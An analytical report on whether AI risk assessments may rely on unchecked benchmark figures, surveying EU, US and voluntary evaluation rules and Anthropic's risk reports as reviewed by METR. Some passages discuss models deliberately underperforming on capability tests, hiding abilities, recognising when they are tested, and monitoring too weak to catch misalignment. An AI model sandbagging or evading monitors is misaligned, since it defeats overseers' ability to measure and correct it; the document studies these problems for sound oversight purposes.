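> Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced about 74% of the 1,507 known software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, with one attempt at each. This figure is from April 2026 and was revised from 67% after Anthropic changed its test software. We found no independent run of the test, and the test does not measure how well the model finds new flaws.

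The sentence is long, and an editor will want to shorten it. The number of tasks and the earlier score can go in a note. "Anthropic reports", "known" and "we found no independent run" should stay in the text, because without them the sentence would read like the consultant's slide again.

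## What do AI laws, codes and evaluation standards require?

The main AI laws and standards in Europe and the United States don't require anyone to reproduce an outside figure before relying on it. The binding laws apply to companies that develop or sell AI, so an economist who copies a developer's score into a report has no duties under them. Their rules on evidence mostly concern the companies' own tests, and the detailed advice on choosing and checking benchmarks is voluntary.

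### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies whose models have "systemic risk" face the heaviest duties. Under Article 51, a model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities.

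Under the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it equals or surpasses what has been "recorded in the most advanced" models, so nobody can apply the definition without results for other companies' models. A developer above the computing threshold can argue that its model doesn't meet the definition, but will usually need competitors' scores to do so. The Act doesn't specify who must have recorded those scores or with what test setup, which can make a large difference. For example, CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 about six months further behind the leading US models than DeepSeek's own figures did.

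The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". The annex names no benchmark and doesn't require the Commission to run any tests itself. Leaving the benchmarks open was sensible, because the best models have since reached the ceiling of most tests that were popular when the Act passed in 2024. But the Commission could designate a model because of a faulty score, and the developer would have to wait six months to ask for a reassessment.

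So far, the computing threshold mostly determines which companies have these duties, and a rough outside estimate is often enough to apply it. For the training run in the earlier example, the estimates ranged from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, all above the EU's limit. However, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warned that hundreds of models may exceed the limit within a few years. Their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, suggests that the Commission explore thresholds based on capability. Published scores could then become the deciding evidence for whether a company has these duties.

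Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Under Annex XI, their technical documentation must include "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". This documentation is for regulators, so outside assessors may never see it.

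### Background research under the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code explains in more detail how a developer can meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes following the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but not as "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

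Measure 3.1 is the Code's main provision on outside data: "Signatories will gather model-independent information relevant to the systemic risk." The suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, surveys, and market analyses of what other models can do. How far a company has to search depends on the risk.

Measure 3.1 does not require signatories to verify the information they find or to record where a figure came from. Yet they must take this information into account when they estimate the probability and severity of harm, and when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In September 2025, a company could have used the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks in its risk estimate without checking it, and still have followed the measure's wording. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, might object that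 such research was not "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the company would not have broken any specific rule on checking.

The Code is stricter about forecasts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk tier, and they may use surveys and forecasts made with other companies. They must justify the estimate, including its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Adding the same words to Measure 3.1 would be an easy improvement.

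Whether a company has to protect a model from theft can also depend on outside data. Signatories to the Code commit to securing their models, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The Code doesn't specify how to compare them. By DeepSeek's own figures, the downloadable DeepSeek V4 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, so a closed model from December 2025 that is slightly weaker than Opus 4.6 would be exempt. By CAISI's figures, V4 was well behind Opus 4.6, so the closed model was probably stronger than V4 and would need protection. The company that owns the closed model therefore has a reason to prefer DeepSeek's figures, even though they favor a competitor.

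### Tests of the developer's own model

Signatories face much more demanding rules when they test their own models. Under Appendix 3, the evaluations in a full risk assessment need "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can show this with large samples, repeated runs and measures against contamination, among other things.
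- **External validity:** the results are a suitable "proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". This is close to construct validity.
- **Reproducibility:** other people could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A test can meet the Code's reproducibility requirement without anyone having reproduced it. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to show reproducibility, joined by "and/or", including successful reproduction by an independent third party, peer review, secure release of test materials to the AI Office, and use of publicly available tools. Requiring a full rerun of every test would be expensive and delay releases, so this flexibility is understandable. But an assessor who reads that a result meets the Code's standard should not assume that someone has repeated the test.

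Appendix 3, which sets the three requirements, doesn't apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories can run between full assessments. It also doesn't cover the outside figures they collect under Measure 3.1.

Each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, unless the Office allows a short delay. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 16.4% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, five random samples include at least one faulty task only 59% of the time (1 − 0.836⁵), and the reader still has to notice the fault. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public usually can't. Signatories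 publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Signatories must also update the report when new developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified was faulty and contaminated could trigger such an update if a company's safety case relied on the benchmark. This is one of the Code's best provisions, because few other rules on AI evidence require anyone to correct an old assessment.

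### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model too. Independent means having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A single paid job probably doesn't create dependence, but a small organisation that gets most of its income from one AI company would struggle to qualify.

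The external evaluators have to test the model, but they don't have to rerun the developer's own tests. Their results may support the developer's conclusion without confirming any of its numbers, as with AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. So an assessor can't assume that every score in a system card has been verified just because an external evaluator tested the model.

Evaluators are also supposed to get adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted that work toward meeting the Code's requirements.

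A developer can go without external evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the situation in its Model Report. It can also skip external evaluation if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer".

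### How a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer"

This exemption rests partly on a comparison of benchmark scores. The developer applies it separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons:

1. **Choose a safe reference model.** It must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
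2. **Confirm enough knowledge of the reference model.** The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. **Compare the risk scenarios.** The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
4. **Compare benchmark scores.** On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", the new model's scores must all be "lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
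5. **Look for other differences.** Nothing known about the new model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards may suggest a materially higher risk.
6. **Add a safety margin.** The margin should cover measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model.
7. **Justify the result in the Model Report.**

The developer does not need external evaluation for that risk and no longer has to give independent evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

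A developer can't complete step 4 by copying leaderboard scores, because the benchmarks "must have been run pursuant to Measure 3.2", which covers the developer's own evaluations. This helps guard against unchecked outside data. It is less clear whether both models need to be run at the same time with the same harness. Suppose a new model scores 70% on CyberGym and the reference model is Claude Opus 4.6. The new model would fail the comparison against Anthropic's original score for Opus 4.6, 66.6%, but pass against the revised score, 73.8%. A careful developer would run both models under the same settings, and the AI Office should insist on it.

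The "negligible margin of error" is also hard to apply. Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions, the reference model's true score is 60% and the new model's is 65%. If the two runs are independent, the difference between the measured scores has a standard error of nearly five points. The new model will score no higher than the reference model about one time in six. If the developer may ignore gaps of up to five points, the new model will pass about half the time.

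A strict reading causes the opposite problem. If two models are equally capable, the new one has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, so across ten independent benchmarks it would score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. A developer can improve its odds by comparing fewer benchmarks, and the Code sets no minimum. The AI Office could fix this by asking for a combined comparison over many questions, with a limit on how much better the new model might plausibly be.

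The Code doesn't specify whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small increases in a risk could add up to a large one without an external evaluator ever testing for it.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover and adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

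The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

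A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply risks a fine. If the reply is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. The EU can therefore check a developer's score by rerunning the test, but no rule requires it to do so before relying on the score.

The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 15 of the Act will then require providers to declare the accuracy of their high-risk systems in the instructions for use, which will give assessors many more first-party figures to quote.

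### Federal drafts in the United States

The US government's guidance on benchmarks is voluntary and still in draft. NIST announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. It doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. CAISI, the centre that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

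The draft is mainly for technical staff who test models, but NIST also hopes to help people who read the results, such as those buying AI systems. Its advice falls into three parts:

- **Choosing benchmarks.** Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then document what each benchmark really measures, and whether it tests the ability directly or only serves as a proxy, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, explains.
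- **Running tests.** Evaluators should document their settings and debug the test. They should also think carefully before giving a model internet access, because it might look up the answers.
- **Reporting results.** Evaluators should give a standard error or confidence interval, share details and data, and "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

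The draft's last practice, on reporting qualified claims, is the most useful for people who quote others' results. Smith summarises it as a warning against generalising a score beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure. The IMF note generalised in this way when it presented Mythos Preview's CyberGym score as a measure of "vulnerability research". But the draft is written for evaluators, and someone who copies their result into another document can easily drop the qualification.

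*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, goes further than the draft and recommends running each task several times and not presenting a single run as evidence of reliable capability. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy did. An average score doesn't show how reliable an agent is. One agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both score 70%, so an assessor who has only the published average can't tell which agent it describes. A user can work around the first agent's failures by giving those tasks to a person, but the second agent could fail on any task and would complete a given task five times in a row only 17% of the time.

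*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), another NIST draft, published in August 2026, describes a four-stage method that helps an organisation design tests around its own goals. Comments closed on October 6. The method mainly covers producing new data, so it offers less help with data taken from outside sources. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft, apparently this one, discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. If a system has been optimised for a benchmark, its score may therefore reveal little about how well it will work in practice.

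### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and has further requirements for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

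The law doesn't require developers to publish their full test setup or to have anyone reproduce a result. It does prohibit them from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances" are exempt.

This creates only limited liability for using a bad figure. An exaggerated score on an ordinary programming test probably has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that repeats someone else's wrong figure about a serious danger could argue that it acted in good faith. The courts would then have to decide whether it was reasonable not to trace the figure. I expect that to depend on how much the developer's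 conclusion relied on it.

 

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law and appear to have removed the replication clause. Losing it is a pity, because keeping such records costs little compared with running the tests. Repeat offenders face penalties of up to $3 million, which is higher than in California.

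### The International Network's advice

The most practical guidance on using other people's benchmarks is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It is not binding, does not cover how to interpret results, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

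Evaluators should begin by surveying public benchmarks. For each candidate, they should document what it claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, and read some of the questions where possible. They should also consider whether the benchmark is too easy for the best models, whether it has enough questions, and how likely contamination is. An assessor who only wants to quote a score could also benefit from these checks.

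The guidance recommends using earlier results to check new ones. Evaluators should consider whether others have reported scores on the same benchmark, "which can be useful for validation and contextualisation". Before a full run, they should check that their results are "broadly consistent with developer-reported scores or other published evaluations", and investigate any large discrepancy. This is meant to catch setup faults, such as a hosting company serving a degraded version of the model.

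This comparison is a good use of unchecked data, because a mismatch only prompts the evaluator to look for a problem. But the guidance recommends doing it on the exploratory set, for which it suggests about two to five questions. Suppose a developer reports 80% and the evaluator tries five questions. Even if nothing is wrong, the model will get three or fewer right 26% of the time. If a faulty host has cut the model's true success rate to 60%, the model will still get four or five right 34% of the time. Five questions can reveal blank answers, but detecting a 20-point drop requires a much larger sample.

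Comparing a new result with the developer's score can also bias the result. An evaluator who gets a lower score may keep adjusting the setup until the gap closes, and then stop. An evaluator who gets a matching score may not look for errors at all. The two scores will then tend to agree even if the developer's was too high, and a later reader may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting their first result and every change they made afterwards. The International Network recommends documenting each change and its effect.

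Another recommendation is that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of a test's questions and report a score only on the remaining 20–30%, so that the settings aren't tuned to the questions being scored. This makes published scores harder to reproduce exactly. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, it leaves about 40 to 59 for scoring. At a score of 80%, the standard error would be about five to six points, compared with about three on the full set. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who wants to check a published score should run the full set with the published settings.

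The International Network says it built on the NIST draft, and CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting where members reached a preliminary consensus on the subject. The agreement between this document and the NIST draft therefore does not independently confirm that the advice is right.

### Voluntary reporting standards

*STREAM*, a 2025 proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, covers how developers report chemical and biological tests in their system cards. The researchers, who consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, ask developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it and elicited the model's abilities, how well people do on the same test, and how the results affected their decision. A three-page template makes this fairly easy to follow. A report that meets the standard gives outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous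 a test is, but they still have to trust that the developer ran it as described.

*Audit Cards*, published by Staufer and colleagues the same year, focuses on the evaluators. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. An audit card for METR's work on Mythos 5.1 would prominently state the ten-day limit and the reliance on Anthropic's data.

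Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that run from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. An assessor could use a published level to estimate roughly how much of a company's evidence the auditor had taken on trust, but would still need to read the audit report to find out whether the auditor had checked a particular score.

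### Requirements compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Source named | Method given | Result reproduced | Unchecked status disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding | No | Yes, to regulators, for the developer's own tests | No, but the AI Office can run its own evaluations | No |
| EU Code, background research (Measure 3.1) | Voluntary | No | No | No | No |
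| EU Code, tests of the developer's model | Voluntary | Yes, for external evaluators' reports | Yes, to the AI Office | No, but tests must be reproducible | Partly; developers must explain why they used no external evaluator |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Yes, for the benchmark | Yes | No | Partly, through qualified claims |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | In summary | No | Partly; large developers state how far third parties took part |
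| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No | In summary | No | Much as in California |
| International Network's best practice | Voluntary | Yes, for the benchmark and model version | Yes | No, but evaluators compare results with published scores | No |
| *STREAM* | Voluntary | Not its focus | Yes | No | Not its focus |
| *Audit Cards* | Voluntary | Yes, for the auditor | Yes | No | Partly, through details of access and review |
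| Assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Proposal | Not their focus | Yes, to the auditor | Depends on the audit | Partly, through the published level |

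## When may a risk conclusion rest on unchecked data?

A risk conclusion can rest on unchecked data if no plausible error would change the decision, or if the data point to danger and the response is a reversible precaution. It shouldn't rest on an unchecked low score or a developer's assurance when that is the main reason for leaving out safeguards against a catastrophe. Anthropic has published a conclusion that rests on roughly that kind of support. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of other evidence.

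### The case for relying on unchecked data

The best argument for using unchecked data is that an assessor who relies only on independently checked data can cover far less. With $200,000, an assessor could rerun four tests at $50,000 each or trace 400 figures at $500 of staff time each. Bengio and colleagues could have reproduced at most a small fraction of their 1,451 references. A report limited to that fraction would have left out most of the risks, and omitting a risk can mislead a government more than a score that is off by five points.

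Relying on outside results also lets specialists do the work they are good at, since few organisations employ both virologists and hackers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says that developers of a model behind the frontier can usually compare its benchmark scores with those of a model that has already had a full assessment. They run the benchmarks themselves but rely on the earlier conclusion about risk. This saves the Forum's members money, but the logic is sound. If a thorough study found that a strong model couldn't help a novice make a weapon, there would be little to learn from repeating it with a weaker model.

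Sometimes only the developer has the data. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) carries a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argues that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of AI progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. An assessor who would not use any company figures would have little to say about that pace.

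Outside checks are also slow. METR began its official review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on March 6 and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review doesn't cover.

### The case against

The most serious objection to developers' figures is that every figure can be accurate while the overall picture is too favourable, because a developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to try on each and which results to publish. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic itself warned in November 2026 that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic added that results can change with details as small as the arrangement of the answer options.

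Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, extends the objection to outside evaluators. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. If that is right, an assessor who replaces Anthropic's figure with METR's gains less independence than it seems.

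Assessors who rely on the same unchecked data can also all make the same mistake. One example is Anthropic's September 2026 view of Mythos Preview as a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone allowed that reading. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and a one-time jump no longer fitted the data.

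Relying on unchecked data is more of a problem when the stakes are high, because a source that is right 99 times out of 100 isn't good enough if the remaining error could contribute to a disaster. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of its risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks it should at least do so next time.

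The arguments for and against relying on unchecked data mostly concern different figures. There is a convincing case for leaving the hundreds of figures that give context unchecked, but not the handful that decide the outcome.

### How much checking is worth paying for

A simple rule can help an assessor decide what to check. Checking a figure is worthwhile if

cost of checking < *p* × *q* × *L*

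- *p* is the chance that the figure is materially wrong.
- *q* is the chance that correcting it would change the decision.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision.

Suppose a ministry would lose $5 million by choosing the wrong AI system, and its choice depends partly on a published score. If the score has a 20% chance of being materially wrong, and a correction would have a 10% chance of changing the choice, checking is worth up to 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $100,000. Based on Aldasoro and colleagues' cost estimate, that would pay for repeating AISI's simulated network attacks with Mythos Preview. If a correction would have only a 0.1% chance of changing the choice, checking is worth up to $1,000. In that case, the ministry should trace the score to its source and read the method, but not rerun the test.

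In this rule, *q* is high for deciding evidence and low for background evidence. Even background evidence is often worth the cheapest checks, since an hour spent finding the original source costs perhaps $100.

The rule assumes that a check will find any error. If a partial rerun would catch an error only half the time, the rerun is worth half as much. The rule also includes only one user's benefit. If 50 agencies rely on the same score and each would gain $2,000 from a check, none will pay $60,000 for it, although together they would gain $100,000. This is a good reason for public bodies such as AISI and CAISI to run tests and publish the results.

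The rule works badly when nobody knows the probabilities, and for published scores *p* is always partly a guess. If *p* could be anywhere from 5% to 50% and *q* from 1% to 30%, the most the ministry should spend could be anywhere from $2,500 to $750,000. It can help to work backwards from the cost of the check. A $20,000 rerun is worthwhile if *p* × *q* is more than 0.4%, and people can often tell whether it is, even if they can't give either probability.

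The rule is harder to apply to catastrophic losses. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. Suppose a biology score has a 20% chance of being wrong, and correcting it would have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a decision that prevents a similar pandemic. Checking the score is then worth up to $3.2 million. If the chance that a correction prevents a pandemic is instead one in a hundred million, checking is worth up to $32,000. Nobody can tell these two chances apart, so we can't use the rule to decide how much to spend on checking.

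A developer might also count only its own losses, although most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people. It would then check too little even if it knew the probabilities exactly.

For dangers of this size, it is better to decide in advance what to assume when the evidence is weak. The safer assumption is that the model has the dangerous ability until someone shows that it doesn't, which is much harder than showing that it does.

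### Why a low score shows less than a high one

If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it can break into networks of that kind. One sound public result is enough to show this, provided the model didn't find the answer online or see it in training. If the model fails, the cause may be weak elicitation instead of a lack of ability. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

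Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 2% chance that it would pass the test if it lacked the ability. The table compares two tests. When the ability exists, the test with weak elicitation reveals it 40% of the time, and the other reveals it 95% of the time.

| Elicitation | Chance that the model has the ability if it passes | Chance that the model has the ability if it fails |
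|---|---|---|
| Weak (reveals it 40% of the time) | 95% | 38% |
| Strong (reveals it 95% of the time) | 98% | 5% |

A pass on a capability test means nearly the same thing however hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, but a failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability only if they tried hard. An assessor can therefore cite a high leaderboard score as a reason for safeguards without knowing much about the setup, but needs to know how hard the testers tried before citing a low score as a reason against them.

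Even several low scores can understate what a model can do if all the testers used the same poor setup. A high score is evidence only of what the test measures.

Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that developers can adapt into their own safety policy, a developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability needs a task that anyone with the ability could almost certainly do. It then has to show that the model can't do the task even with the effort a malicious person with full access to the model might make, including further training on harmful tasks, the best available tools and several copies of the model working together. A developer that can't rule out the ability must add safeguards or stop development and deployment until it has them.

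### Lighter testing for weaker models

Most of METR's template explains how developers can avoid expensive tests when a model is far behind the best ones. A developer can skip these tests if the model scores below set limits on every listed benchmark and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. The benchmarks include general tests such as MMLU and cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models works similarly.

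The developer runs these benchmarks on its own model, so the outside data are the published scores of other models and human experts that METR provides as reference points. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biology lab protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. METR leaves the score limits blank but wants them well below the reference scores.

This margin justifies using a low score as evidence of safety. If a developer set the limit for BioLP-Bench at 10%, a model as good as GPT-4o would score below it only if weak elicitation halved its score. Elicitation can make that much difference, as when Project Zero's tools raised a hacking score from 5% to 100%, but the model would also have to score below every other limit to be judged safe.

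The reference scores need more care than the template requires. For ProtocolQA, another biology test, METR lists a score of 57.4% for GPT-4o, based on the most common of 32 answers to each question. The template allows developers to test their own models that way but doesn't require it. If a developer sets its limit just below 57.4% and lets its model answer each question only once, the model will probably score lower than it would with 32 answers, so its real margin below the limit will be smaller than it looks. Rerunning GPT-4o with one answer per question would solve the problem at little cost.

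METR's example sets the general limit below the best models of early 2024, so the exemption would now cover only models weak by current standards, and a mistake would probably do little harm. If a developer raised the limit every year to keep pace with the frontier, a mistake could do more harm.

### A survey of 16 employees

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the risk that AI will automate research and dramatically speed up technology. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was not close to fully automating research in key fields. To support that conclusion, Anthropic had to show that a frontier model lacked this ability.

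Anthropic's tests no longer provided much support for concluding that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, while a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that level of ability. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement, which seemed steady, but it had little confidence in that estimate.

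The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

METR lists the public evidence it used: the risk report, the system card, early results on the MirrorCode benchmark, its own time-horizon estimates, and general impressions of the model since release. It also saw unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers.

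That material made the survey look much weaker:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.
- Five employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but not those whose answers implied low risk.
- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short, so Anthropic's summary was wrong about that person.
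- The survey introduced itself as a main input for ruling the ability in or out, and the table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It said the employee who never directly answered "was clearly answering something different". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the result and add the missing word "modest".

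METR (2026) writes in its summary that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The record of public use is rather loose outside data, but it avoids some of the weakness of a low test score because many users had a strong incentive to get the most out of the model and tried far more approaches than any test team could. An assessor can't use this argument for an unreleased model.

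METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example if people still chose the direction and AI did everything else. Even a perfect survey about replacing entry-level researchers would not have ruled out such acceleration.

### What unpublished evidence changed

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5. In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

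Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

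Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. After its feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor clarifications and kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had also conceded some of the uncertainty in its August report, which lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might more often recognise when someone is testing them.

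METR had much more access for its study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November. Anthropic provided internal data and let METR interview staff over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted by thezvi), and thought AI's own help was a large part of the reason.

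This changed METR's view of the August report's claims about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The access was therefore most useful for judging whether the models had crossed that threshold, a question on which outsiders had very little evidence.

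Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The danger of helping other companies accelerate is real, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

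### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving this access to six METR staff. According to McCandlish, METR's November study was separate from this programme.

An embedded evaluator can check things that no reader of a risk report can. With enough access, the six could read individual survey answers instead of a summary, test an unreleased model, or check whether a monitoring system catches what the company believes it catches.

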